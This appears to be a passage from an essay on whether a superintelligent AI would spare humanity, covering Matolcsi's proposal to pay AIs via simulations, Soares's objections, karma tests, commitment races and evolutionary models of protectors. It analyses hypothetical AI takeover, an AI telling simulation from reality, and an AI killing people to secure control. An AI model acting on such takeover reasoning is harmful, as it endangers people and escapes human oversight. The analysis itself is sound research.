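David Matolcsi's 2024 proposal deals with this by paying the AI outside the simulation. It assumes that in some worlds humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and go on to settle a large part of the universe. They then do the following:

1. They simulate many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just capable of taking over.
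2. They wait for an AI to take over in a simulation and watch what it does. To pass, it must leave the humans unharmed and stop anyone from building another dangerous AI. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. If it passes, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

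An AI that has really taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. In Matolcsi's simple example, half of all civilisations align their AI, meaning that it shares their goals, and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 lose control to a real AI, and the other 50 run 100 simulations between them. An AI that knows only that it has just taken over a planet should therefore put the chance that it is being simulated at 100/150, or 2/3. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet with probability 1/3 and gains ten with probability 2/3, for an expected gain of about 6.3 planets.

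A CDT agent that is unsure whether its world is real has a reason to bind itself to sparing weaker agents, but it has to rewrite itself before it becomes clever enough to find out. Once it knew its world was real, it would otherwise have no reason to go on sparing anyone. An updateless agent would go on sparing them even then, just as it pays in counterfactual mugging.

Soares thinks an AI would easily tell reality from a simulation, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation. He also thinks some things are hard to fake, such as how a stock market reacts to very clever trades. Matolcsi answers that this rules out simulations run by people today but not those run by a civilisation that controls galaxies.

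Soares also thinks the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about the outside world, and he seems to be right. In the example, the successful civilisations give 1,000 planets in total, and the real AIs give up 50. If each successful civilisation had instead predicted what the AIs would do, without simulating anything, and devoted 20 planets to their goals, the AIs would still get 20 planets for each one they gave up. Matolcsi accepts this, but he isn't sure that the first AI to take over will reason so well. The simulations are meant to influence an AI that responds only to rewards its own act might cause.

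### What a small share costs

For an AI that values every planet equally, the price is easy to work out. Let *w* be the weight of the worlds in which humans win and 1 − *w* the weight of those in which the AI wins. A world's weight is how much it counts when the AI adds up resources across worlds. Let *k* be the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing humanity, and *f* the share of theirs that winning humans spend on the AI's goals if they predict that it would do so. If all the worlds are the same size, then:

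- sparing is worth (1 − *w*)(1 − *k*) + *w* × *f*;
- refusing is worth 1 − *w*.

The AI should therefore spare humanity when

$$w \times f > (1 - w) \times k$$

A deal gives the AI a reason to spare the weaker agent only if what the AI gains in the worlds where it is rewarded, weighted by how much those worlds count, exceeds the share it gives up, weighted the same way. The reward must also depend on what the AI would do.

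Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests deliberately cautious numbers. He supposes that evolved beings, such as humans, keep control in 1 per cent of worlds and spend a millionth of their resources on such rescues. The left side is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸, so an AI should be willing to give up about one part in a hundred million. Soares puts the value of a star system at 10⁻²⁴, so this is about ten thousand trillion times the value of one.

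But by sparing Earth, an AI might give up more than a planet or a star system, because doing so could delay its expansion. An AI that wanted to expand as fast as possible might use Earth as its first factory, which would make the planet uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range. If rival aliens are also claiming territory, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million. In that case, Greenblatt's payment would cover one year's delay but not two. Matolcsi hopes to raise about a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources, which would cover one such year only if humans won in more than one world in eleven.

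The payment also wouldn't save people whose deaths helped the AI take over. If killing them raised its chance of success by one in a million, then by sparing them it would give up, in expectation, a millionth of everything it hoped to win. That is about a hundred times what Greenblatt's payers offer. Matolcsi concedes that his proposal wouldn't prevent such killing.

Soares's original essay considered a version of this trade in which the humans offer to reward the AI out of what it gives them. The AI hands over half of its universe-shard, the region reachable from Earth, and the humans use some of it to run simulations and give the AI back 1 per cent of the shard. The AI ends up with 0.51 shards instead of the 1 it could have kept. Matolcsi agrees that this fails. In his version, the reward comes from worlds where the humans won without the AI's help, and the humans ask for much less than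 they offer.

Greenblatt thinks Soares's arguments work against an AI handing over a large share, but fail against shares between a millionth and a trillionth. Even a trillionth would be about a trillion star systems on Soares's figures. When Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for only one planet, Soares agreed that the deal would be worthwhile for the AI if humans won often enough and were willing to give resources in return. Most of their remaining disagreement was about those two conditions.

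### How much do the paying worlds count?

Soares suspects that *w* is very small. He reasons in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and less likely outcomes get less weight. A 20 per cent chance that humanity survives could mean that it survives in a fifth of the branches that start from today. It could also mean that there is one chance in five that humanity survives in nearly all of those branches and four in five that it survives in almost none. Soares thinks the second is closer to the truth, because our present situation probably already settles the outcome, though we don't know which way.

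If survival from here would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses in a row, *w* is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. Soares estimates that the survivors would then struggle to buy even one star for the losers with everything they had. On his own figure for a star system, they could buy about 26, but the difference doesn't much help him or Matolcsi.

Greenblatt replied that Soares's birth depended on a few tiny accidents some decades ago. If his existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one part in ten billion, those accidents changed the share of surviving branches by about that much, which is over a trillion times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even an accident that spared him a week's illness might change it by one part in ten trillion. So either *w* is much larger than 2⁻⁷⁵ or, as Matolcsi argued to Soares, he should give up on AI safety and buy malaria nets.

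Soares answered that he had been talking about branches that split from ours very late, and that going back 50 years would make a big difference. He said people in branches that split off at the last minute would care most about us, because they *are* us, but almost all of them die too. He added that people in branches that split off long ago survive more often, but have many more doomed strangers to think about and no particular reason to choose us.

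Greenblatt's argument gives only a lower limit, and a fairly low one. If *w* were one in ten billion and the survivors spent a millionth of their resources, the payment would cover 10⁻¹⁶ of the AI's resources. That is a hundred million star systems, but far less than the AI would lose from a year's delay in the worst case. Greenblatt called odds like one in ten billion rough for anyone hoping to trade.

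### Would the winners pay, and whom?

The winners don't have to use their resources this way. Soares asks why distant benefactors should choose to help us when they could care about many other things, such as giant gold obelisks. Benefactors who want more flourishing civilisations can create them with fewer resources where they are already in control, since they don't need to fill planets with paperclips there to persuade an AI to allow it. He also guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones. If so, the trade would be bad for humans even without transaction costs.

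Matolcsi agrees that the deal is bad for anyone whose concern for others grows in proportion to the resources available. He would still make it, because he cares much more about his friends and their children not being killed than about a few distant planets. The argument from a chain of civilisations lacked these diminishing returns when every agent valued each star equally. This deal can work even if the AI values every planet equally, as long as the humans don't. The humans needn't all agree to it, because a small minority could give up all the planets needed.

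Wei Dai objects that people today can't commit their descendants to anything. Someone who has survived the arrival of superintelligence no longer needs rescuing, just as an agent that has won a coin toss no longer needs mercy. Dai compares Matolcsi's promise to a child telling his future self to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on toys. Dai doubts it, because people now value extra money less as they get richer, but future utilitarians might not, in which case they would feel the loss of even that fraction.

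Another reader suggested that an AI unsure about all this would assume a 50% chance of payment and still accept. That is reasonable if the AI gives up only a planet, since half the payment would still be worth far more than the planet. But if the AI has to accept a year's delay, halving Greenblatt's expected payment would make the deal not worth taking.

The payers also have to know whom to pay. Soares points out that different losing worlds will contain different AIs, one wanting paperclips and another obelisks, and that the payers can't tell exactly what killed their counterparts. Variety alone isn't a problem, because if one kind of AI wins in 1 per cent of the losing worlds, the payers can spend 1 per cent of the total on its goals, and the break-even condition is the same for every kind. But the deal is weaker if most of the money goes to kinds of AI that never really arise. Soares compares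 the payers' task to working out the exact positions of molecules in a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of its container. It is easy to produce a plausible arrangement, but extremely hard to produce one in which the molecules would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

Matolcsi thought the AI would be just as ignorant as the payers, and that it should accept the offer even if it couldn't tell whether it was a kind of AI that really arises. He and Soares agreed to bet $100 on this and let judges decide, but Soares conceded while they were drafting the terms. He accepted that the payers could wait until some nearby species was about to launch a hostile AI and use that as their sample. He still thinks this is much the same as his earlier expectation that an AI might store scans of its victims' brains and sell them to aliens. He says some aliens might revive us kindly, but others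 would buy the scans for reasons alien to us.

### Is the offer a threat?

An FDT agent refuses blackmail where refusing makes the demand less likely, so Matolcsi needs his offer not to be blackmail. Soares counts it as a threat when someone commits to making an agent worse off to change what it does, even though doing so also leaves them worse off. His example involves an AI that cares only about its own sensory rewards. Humans who survive would create huge numbers of copies of it and give no reward to any copy that refuses to hand over half the universe. If the AI gives in, its many copies average a reward of 0.5. If it refuses and nobody carries out the threat, there is one copy with a reward of 1. Soares expects it to refuse, because an agent that gave in would attract more threats.

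But the people making the threat might carry it out anyway. Soares replies that they would have to do so while certain that it had no effect, whereas if someone makes a threat because it *might* work, their choice depends on the AI's response. If they really would punish the AI for no reason, he thinks it might still do best to ignore them, since other agents could pretend to be just as unreasonable.

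To judge whether an offer is a payment or a threat, it helps to compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had made the offer. Matolcsi's ten planets are a payment to a paperclip-maximiser, because if it refuses, it has as many paperclips as it would have had without him, and the simulated version gets a computer to run on. Nelson's original plan is harder to classify. Switching off a simulated AI stops a computation that would never have started otherwise, but the simulation was meant to frighten the real AI.

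Matolcsi proposes much harsher terms for an AI that mainly wants to survive. It would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that shared human values and would protect it. It would have a 50 per cent chance if it only spared humanity, and at most 25 per cent if it did neither. He regards this offer as a benefit too, since an AI with a one in four chance of survival is better off than one that never existed. Soares disagrees if the AI averages over all its copies. Without the simulations, every copy would be real and safe, so the simulations lower that average. Running the same simulations could therefore be a benefit to one AI and a threat to another, depending on how each combines the outcomes for its copies.

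Even if such an AI gave in, humans might not benefit. Greenblatt points out that anyone else could run the same scheme, so competing simulators would bid for whatever the AI was willing to give away. A rival AI that had already won could also run simulations in which it rewarded young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi came to agree that his harder bargain would probably fail for reasons like these. He still thinks humans could outbid other simulators for Earth, because few others would want it as much.

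### Insurance for badly prepared civilisations

If people in branches like ours nearly all lose, someone else has to provide the resources for a deal. Greenblatt suggested a kind of mutual insurance, in which civilisations that don't yet know how good they are at aligning AI agree that the survivors will rescue the rest. In Soares's example, each survivor spends a millionth of its resources, only one member in a thousand survives, and distance, fees and competing offers reduce the value of the payment by another factor of a thousand. Each losing civilisation would still get a trillionth of its universe.

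He doubted that anyone competent would join, just as people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. Greenblatt replied that they might have agreed to share it when they were all ten years old and none had started smoking. He thought the case was the same as a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi nobody has looked up yet.

Soares argues that the cases differ because an agent can easily ignore a distant digit of pi, while a civilisation's competence affects how it reasons about everything, including whether to join. A capable civilisation would be right to be suspicious of a deal that asks it to decide without using that competence. It would also have better uses for its insurance budget, such as making an offer to the particular AI that a few rogues in its own society might one day launch.

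A participant in the discussion answered that the civilisation's aligned superintelligence would do the trading, and that its reasoning needn't depend on how competent its makers were. It could leave their competence an open question when choosing a policy, as it would the value of a digit of pi.

Greenblatt added that the pool needn't include anyone obviously more capable than us. Soares appears to put the chance of a takeover on Earth at around 85 per cent. If so, Greenblatt argued, Soares should think it very unlikely that more than 99.9 per cent of civilisations that look about as capable as ours will fail, and the remaining 0.1 per cent could provide enough resources to cover everyone. Soares thinks their failures may be very closely correlated, because the problem may be too hard for any civilisation like ours.

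How much this correlation matters depends on whether the AI knows how hard the problem was. Suppose there is an even chance that civilisations like ours can solve it. If they can, 30 per cent of them do; otherwise, practically none do. An AI that doesn't know which is true will average the two and put *w* at 15 per cent, so an offer of a millionth would cover a share of more than a ten-millionth. An AI that has worked out that the problem was too hard will put *w* at almost zero and refuse. For it to accept, both it and its trading partners would have to set aside something they know about logic. Soares says there is still no good account of how an agent should do this.

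### Karma tests

In 2025, Knight Lee proposed "karma tests", which are meant to make an AI doubt even its knowledge of logic. Simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they could edit a simulated AI's mind to prevent some thoughts and make it believe false mathematics. They could also edit its observations so that the false mathematics always gave the right predictions. In particular, they could change its beliefs about the facts that determine who ends up in power, such as how hard it is to align an AI. The AI would then conclude that it ruled its universe, and that no one could have challenged it unless logic itself had been different.

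The simulators then watch how it treats weaker agents. If it is kind to them, the simulators introduce themselves and give it resources in the real world. If it is harsh, they are less generous. Lee wouldn't punish it severely, because the simulators might be in a karma test themselves. Matolcsi had suggested a similar but smaller intervention, tampering with a simulated AI's estimate of humanity's chances so that a real AI couldn't trust a low estimate. He wasn't sure this would be ethical.

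If it works, even the strongest agent in a chain can't be sure that it is the strongest, so the reason to spare weaker agents doesn't fail for the strongest agent and then for each one below it. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text written partly for AIs to read, adds that a simulation testing an AI's benevolence to humans could have an unknown number of levels, so an AI that had got out of one simulation might still be inside another. But an AI that can't trust its own logic also has less reason to trust the reasoning that led it to expect a reward for kindness.

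Karma tests don't specify whom the testers want protected. Matolcsi had listed a related weakness of his own plan, that there might be too many possible simulators, with too many different goals, for an AI to guess what they wanted. He thought this unlikely, because the AI could work out that its simulators were probably descended from people like those in front of it, and would want those people spared. Lee's testers, by contrast, could be anyone. Soares had asked why simulators shouldn't reward an AI for being very good at pursuing its own goals, or for making corkscrews.

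Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is in a test whose designers will give it ten planets for sparing humanity. Sparing humanity then gains it an expected 2 planets and loses it an expected 0.8, because there is an 80 per cent chance that Earth is real and it could have kept it. It should therefore spare humanity. Now suppose it thinks there is also a 15 per cent chance that it is in a test whose designers will give it ten planets for taking Earth. Taking Earth is now worth an expected 1.5 planets from those designers and another 0.65 from Earth itself, if it is real. The total of 2.15 is more than the 2 planets it expects for sparing humanity, so the AI takes Earth.

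Lee extends the lesson to people, asking them to be kind to the unfortunate, to weaker countries and to animals. One of Matolcsi's readers asked whether humans should worry about how they treat crows, in case the descendants of crows built a superintelligence in some other world. Matolcsi thought animals deserved good treatment anyway, and that the argument added a little to the case for it. But he didn't expect many simulators to be testing how humans treat crows. Some of the humans who win may remember fearing that an AI would kill their families and wishing that someone would give it a reason not to, whereas crows had no such thoughts about primates 50 million years ago.

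## Can others exploit or outcompete an agent that protects the weak?

If others know that an agent protects the weak, they have a reason to appear weak, to become weak, or to create weak dependents for it to protect. The agent also has to compete with rivals that don't use resources to protect anyone. Either problem could leave the agent worse off for protecting the weak, even if stronger agents do treat it as it treated others.

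### Pretending to be weak

Suppose it costs an agent 1 unit to protect each claimant, and each claimant who is really weak is worth 1.6 units to it in expected good treatment. These figures fit the chain of civilisations, where sparing a weaker civilisation costs 1 point and being spared is worth 2, for an agent that has an 80 per cent chance of meeting a stronger one that responds to its conduct. An impostor also costs 1 unit but brings nothing in return. If a share *f* of claimants are impostors, the average gain per claimant is

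$$1.6(1-f) - 1$$

This is positive, and the policy benefits the agent, only when *f*, the share of claimants who are false, is below 0.375. With 100 genuine claimants and no impostors, the agent gains 60 units, and adding 60 impostors reduces that gain to zero.

A strong agent could hide its weapons and wealth and ask for protection whenever it would gain more from the protection than it would lose by hiding them. Weakness is harder to prove than strength. An agent can prove that it has a weapon by firing it, but to prove that it has none, it would have to let others inspect every place where it could hide one. Protecting a false claimant can still benefit an agent, though. In a karma test, the weak agents may be props controlled by the simulators, who will still reward an agent for sparing them.

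The protector could check each claim. If a check costs *c* and never makes a mistake, the protector pays *c* for every claimant and gains 0.6 from each genuine one. The policy then pays as long as *f* is below 1 − *c*/0.6:

| Cost of checking each claimant | Share of false claimants at which the policy stops paying |
|---|---|
| No checks | 37.5% |
| 0.06 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% |

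Checks that use more than 0.375 units lower the limit instead of raising it. A check uses *c* units and saves 1 unit if it catches an impostor, so checking is better than protecting everyone only when *f* is greater than *c*. Mistakes also lower the limit. If a check uses 0.1 units and misjudges one in ten genuine claimants and one in ten impostors, the limit falls from 83 to about 69 per cent. It falls further if stronger agents blame the protector for turning away genuine claimants.

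The share of impostors also depends on the protector's policy. Suppose an impostor gains 1 unit from protection and loses 0.2 by pretending. Pretending is then worthwhile unless the protector catches more than 80 per cent of impostors. If everyone knows that the protector checks all claims, hardly anyone will pretend, and the checks will seem wasteful. Once the claimants have decided whether to pretend, a CDT agent that expects them all to be genuine skips the checks. Impostors who can predict this will turn up. An FDT agent facing impostors who predict its policy keeps checking, even though it almost never finds one.

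### Creating weak agents and becoming weak

A check for weakness won't stop a rival from manufacturing weak dependents, because the dependents really are weak. Suppose a rival can create a small, helpless mind for 0.01 units, and it puts one on each of a thousand stars that it wants to keep. An agent that never takes a weak agent's home must leave all thousand stars alone, and the rival has spent only 10 units. Helping the weak is even more open to abuse than merely sparing them, because the rival can also make the protector support the dependents.

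Protection can stop being worthwhile when there are too many claimants, even if all of them are genuine. The figure of 1.6 per claimant holds only if the protector's reward grows with the number of agents it protects. But a stronger agent might give it the same credit for protecting ten as for a thousand. If a protective policy is worth 160 units in good treatment however many agents it covers, it no longer yields a net gain once there are 160 claimants.

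An agent might also weaken itself to qualify for protection. Suppose a protector gives 1 unit to anyone who has less than 2. A neighbour with 2.3 units destroys 0.4, receives the 1 unit and ends up with 2.9. The protector loses 1 unit, and 0.4 units are wasted. The neighbour could do even better by lending the 0.4 to a friend and taking it back later. If it destroys a weapon instead, the protector may be glad to give the unit, because it no longer has to fear that neighbour.

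### Committing first

A weak agent can also demand more than the protector meant to give. Suppose the protector receives its 1.6 units of good treatment only if the weak agent survives, and the weak agent binds itself to self-destruct unless it gets 1.5 units instead of 1. The protector gains 0.1 if it agrees and nothing if it refuses, so it agrees if it considers only what happens next. Other weak agents then ask for just under 1.6, and the policy gains the protector almost nothing. Weak agents can punish the protector this way only because its policy makes it benefit from their survival. The threat would not work if stronger agents gave the protector credit for a fair offer that the weak agent refused.

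*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether past bad behaviour created their options. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and not retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who throws out their steering wheel first wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each agent therefore wants to commit itself before the other does. In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent moves second if it has already learned of the other's commitment when it chooses, regardless of which agent acts earlier by the clock.

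An FDT protector would normally refuse the demand for 1.5, as it refuses blackmail. But refusing deters only agents that consider the protector's policy before committing themselves. A weak agent that commits without considering it will destroy itself if the protector refuses. The protector would gain 0.1 by meeting the demand in that case, but if it is known to do so, others have a reason to commit without considering its policy.

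Updateless agents could make the race worse. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thinks agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible, while they still know little about each other. In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and resolve to punish bullies heavily. One judges fair division by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and each treats a demand for more than its own solution allows as bullying. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. Two protectors might also go to war over how to treat a weak species. One might leave the species its home planet and consider this merciful, when the other has committed to punishing anyone who takes the rest of the species' star system.

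Devastating threats are fairly rare among humans, but Kokotajlo gives reasons to expect more of them from AIs. An AI could commit itself by changing its own code, and others might find its commitments easier to believe. It might also care less about its reputation, particularly if it doubts that other powerful agents exist. An AI persuaded by the chain argument wouldn't doubt this, so it would have more reason than most to avoid being known for giving in. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

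There is no agreed solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the method might have a more limited use in preventing disaster when the two sides' demands overlap slightly. Under another proposal, commitments would become binding only after a compulsory delay, when each party could confirm or withdraw its own based on what the others had decided. Everyone would have to adopt the same protocol, and it could start new races over the final decisions.

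### What the defences give up

A protector could limit its protection to agents that spare others. If it can read their records, this excludes exploiters that pretend to be weak. It doesn't exclude newly made dependents, which have never had anyone in their power, or a neighbour that has a clean record and destroys some of its wealth to qualify as weak. The protector would also leave weak agents unprotected if they have mistreated even weaker ones.

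This defence works only if someone is willing to act against exploiters. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) analyses a norm based on standing, under which an agent can forgive a wrongdoer and stay in good standing. Without errors, the norm is stable in every prisoner's dilemma, but it fails in stag hunts, games where cooperating with a cooperator gives a higher payoff than exploiting one. Agents that cooperate with everybody can spread there because they do better than agents that refuse to cooperate with wrongdoers.

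The same thing can happen in the chain of civilisations. C got 5 points for punishing B and 4 for forgiving it, because exploiting B was worth 3 and sparing it only 2. If a war with B would destroy so much that exploiting it was worth only 1.5, C would get 3.5 for punishing B and still get 4 for forgiving it. C would therefore forgive B, and B could exploit A safely. The threat to withhold protection from exploiters is credible only when the protector profits from exploiting them.

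A protector can limit its losses by capping the total resources it uses. Suppose there are 100 genuine claimants and 900 impostors. A protector that accepts everyone uses 1,000 units and gets back 160, for a loss of 840. If it has a budget of 100 units and chooses claimants by lottery, it will protect about 10 genuine ones and lose about 84 units. But this leaves about 90 genuine claimants unprotected, and the policy still produces a net loss whenever more than 37.5 per cent of claimants are false. The protector could instead set a cap for each creator, so that a rival would gain nothing by making a second dependent. But a creator with a billion real people in its care would then get no more than a creator with one, and rivals would have a reason to pose as many separate creators.

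An FDT agent might instead refuse to protect any agent that has shaped itself or its dependents to exploit the policy. If rivals predict the refusal, they have little reason to try. This resembles refusing to give in to a threat, because the neighbour who burned 0.4 units made itself worse off only to change what the protector did.

To apply this rule, the protector has to work out what a claimant would have done under a different policy, and FDT has no general method for doing this. The rule also harms manufactured dependents, who never chose to be created, and a stronger agent might see only that the protector abandoned them. Taken literally, the rule would even exclude agents that spare the weak in order to be spared themselves, because they too have adapted to other agents' protective policies. The protector could narrow the rule to exclude only those whose adaptation leaves it worse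 off than if it had protected nobody. It would then have to estimate how much good treatment each claimant brings, which is the most speculative number in the calculation.

### FDT agents under selection

A protector that nobody can fool might still lose to rivals that take what it leaves alone. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) studied how FDT agents fare in a population where successful agents multiply, using a simulation of 10,000 agents playing one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A third always defected (representing CDT agents), a third always cooperated and a third followed FDT. The payoffs were 10, 7, 4 and 1. This is the same game as the earlier one with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because each payoff is three times the earlier one plus one.

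Each agent saw a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent as another FDT agent. These are the average scores in the first generation:

| | Against defectors | Against unconditional cooperators | Against FDT agents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT agent** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| **Defector** | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
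| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In each generation, agents met 100 random opponents. One per cent of agents then reproduced and 1 per cent died, with the odds favouring high scorers, and 0.1 per cent changed type at random. FDT agents tended to take over, even when CDT agents started with a large majority. Without the random changes of type, a CDT majority of about nine to one persisted. The FDT agents also needed to recognise each other fairly well. When the signal they used for this was right 60 per cent of the time or less, they never cooperated and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win when it was right around 65 per cent of the time.

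Topper shows that FDT agents can flourish, but they do so while exploiting every unconditional cooperator they identify. Suppose we replace these FDT agents with protectors, which defect only when the signal identifies a defector. In the first generation, protectors would average 5.9 points and defectors 6.2, because protectors pass up the 10 points they could take from each cooperator. If protectors and defectors were equally common, protectors would pull ahead only once cooperators fell below about a quarter of the population. Selection could reduce cooperators to that level, but it would kill off most of the agents that protectors are supposed to protect.

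No type in Topper's population punishes agents for exploiting cooperators. If the population had included enough third-party enforcers, the FDT agents might have spared the cooperators too. The model also assumes that FDT agents who see the same signal always act alike. Whether agents with different designs would do so is the same unsettled question as what *s* is.

### When does evolution favour moral agents?

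Economists have asked what preferences would evolve if agents couldn't see each other's. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and morality. A purely moral agent, in their sense, does what would give it the best payoff if everyone else did the same. The mixed agent, which they call *homo moralis*, has a utility function that *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) writes as

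$$u(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the agent's own payoff when it does *x* and the other does *y*, and *k* is the weight it gives to morality. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if the other player cooperates, cooperating has a utility of 2 and defecting 3 − 2*k*. If the other player defects, cooperating has a utility of 2*k* and defecting 1. *Homo moralis* therefore cooperates when *k* is above one half.

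If an FDT agent's opponent has a probability *s* of running the same procedure, the agent does the same calculation with *s* in place of *k*. But unlike *s*, which describes how two agents' choices are connected, *k* describes what an agent cares about. An agent with a high *k* does what would be best if everyone did it, even when it knows that nobody else will.

Alger and Weibull found that the stable value of *k* equals an index of how strongly agents tend to meet their own type. The index is 1 if they meet only their own type and 0 if they meet at random. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that random matching therefore produces purely selfish agents.

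The theorem about *homo moralis* doesn't support the general claim that moral behaviour beats every other strategy in the long run, though the proponent of an alliance to protect the weak cites the research as evidence for it. When A and B choose, before the coin toss that makes one of them strong, what they will do if they win, *homo moralis* chooses to spare the loser only if *k* is above one half. For a small minority of protectors to evolve such a *k*, about half of their encounters would have to be with each other. That could happen among colonies with a common founder, but civilisations that arose independently would probably meet more or less at random.

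Protectors do better if agents can see each other's preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) describes earlier work by Eddie Dekel and colleagues, who studied agents that meet at random. They found that when preferences are visible, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can survive, but when preferences are hidden, self-interest wins. In the chain of civilisations, sparing a weaker neighbour gives the higher total, so visible preferences would favour it.

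Wang and Wu find that when agents can choose their partners, those who want the highest total payoff can lose out, because they may accept a small share of it. Agents who value only dealings with their own type, and seek the highest total payoff within those dealings, do at least as well as any competitor. This holds even when types are hidden, because such agents always have a reason to leave other partners and pair up with each other. But a weak civilisation that a stronger one has found usually can't leave for a better partner, so this kind of selection may do little to protect it.

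### A simulation with unequal power

Joseph Chu wrote a simulation in which, unlike in these models, an agent can grow strong by exploiting others and then use that strength against them. Its players repeatedly play prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs that depend on how many points each player has, and a player whose points fall to zero dies. The simulation publicly labels a player an aggressor if it defects first against a player that isn't an aggressor.

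Some players are Opportunists. They defect against weaker players but play tit-for-tat with others, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Avengers never defect first against innocent players, however weak. They never forgive a player that defects against them, and they retaliate against anyone who has attacked someone else.

By default, 60 of the 150 players have cooperative strategies. On average, about a quarter of these cooperative players survive to round 200, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the others. In a population of 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survive on average and no Opportunists do. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlives everyone else. Enforcers, a milder type that opens by defecting against aggressors but otherwise plays tit-for-tat, are not enough to prevent this.

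Chu also replaced the public label with alliances, whose members treat anyone who attacks one of them as an enemy. The cooperative players still won most of the time, even when others mistook the victim of an attack for the attacker half the time, although Opportunists then won slightly more often and slightly fewer cooperative players survived. Chu thinks this is because players who keep attacking fellow members eventually get caught.

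These results are encouraging for protectors, but Chu chose how many Avengers to include. A real agent would need a reason to become one, and it can do worse by punishing strangers' attackers than by leaving that to others. A commenter asked why agents would decide whom to cooperate with by their record of aggression rather than by something else. Chu answered that doing so greatly improves their chances of survival, and hoped this would be obvious enough for many agents to converge on it. Players can also meet again after their relative strength has changed, so an Opportunist's surviving victim may later threaten it. Weaker agents with no prospect of growing stronger are in a worse position.

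Unequal power harms cooperation more when nobody avenges third parties. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* combines evolutionary game theory with agent-based simulations of players who reciprocate only their own partner's actions. Differences in power made cooperation less likely to evolve in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where each player would like the other to clear the road but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. The contrast with Chu's simulation suggests that the protection there comes mostly from the Avengers.

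### Do exploiters expand faster?

Exploiters might grow so quickly that by the time they meet a protector, nobody can punish them. One critic of the alliance imagines two civilisations that start out equal. One accepts the burden of accommodating weaker allies, while the other seizes whatever it can. Neither the critic nor the alliance's proponent is sure which would win when they met. The proponent suggests that members should concentrate on growth and defence at first, keeping weak civilisations safe on small "islands" that take very few resources.

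A small loss from protecting the weak can compound if civilisations reinvest everything they have. Suppose an exploiter doubles in size every period, and a protector ends each period 1 per cent smaller than it would have been as an exploiter. After 69 periods, the protector is about half the exploiter's size.

But exploiting others can't make a civilisation expand faster than light. If both civilisations already expand at close to that speed, and the protector started one year late because it spared somebody, it stays one year behind. After a million years, the volume it has reached is about three parts in a million smaller. If the two started 1,000 light years apart, they meet half a light year closer to the protector's home than they would have otherwise.

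The objection is therefore strongest early on, when a civilisation or an AI is still building up its industry and has rivals nearby. A protector can wait until it is rich to help the weak, but it has to spare them from the start, or they may not survive that long. An AI that arises on an inhabited planet and has close competitors would have to leave land and energy to the inhabitants just when it could gain most from using those resources itself. If it had no competitors, it could spare the inhabitants without the risk of being outgrown. But if it also expected never to meet any, it would lose much of its selfish reason to spare them.

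## Which weaker agents does self-interested protection leave out?

An agent that protects the weak for its own gain has no reason to protect those whose treatment makes no difference to it. David Hume described such a case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will.

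Hume argued that people keep rules of property because the rules are useful, and that the stronger side would gain nothing by keeping them with much weaker creatures. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, describes the missing condition as a rough equality of power. The weaker creatures may still be intelligent. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior status.

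Hume said that animals were plainly powerless against us, but his other examples show that the strong can be wrong about who is powerless. He said Europeans' superiority had tempted them to imagine that American Indians were powerless too, and that they had thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He thought women usually had enough influence to break up the alliance of men against them.

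What Hume calls humanity protects weaker creatures through the stronger party's concern for them. Without that concern, self-interest gives us a reason to protect them only if someone's conduct towards us depends on how we treat them.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

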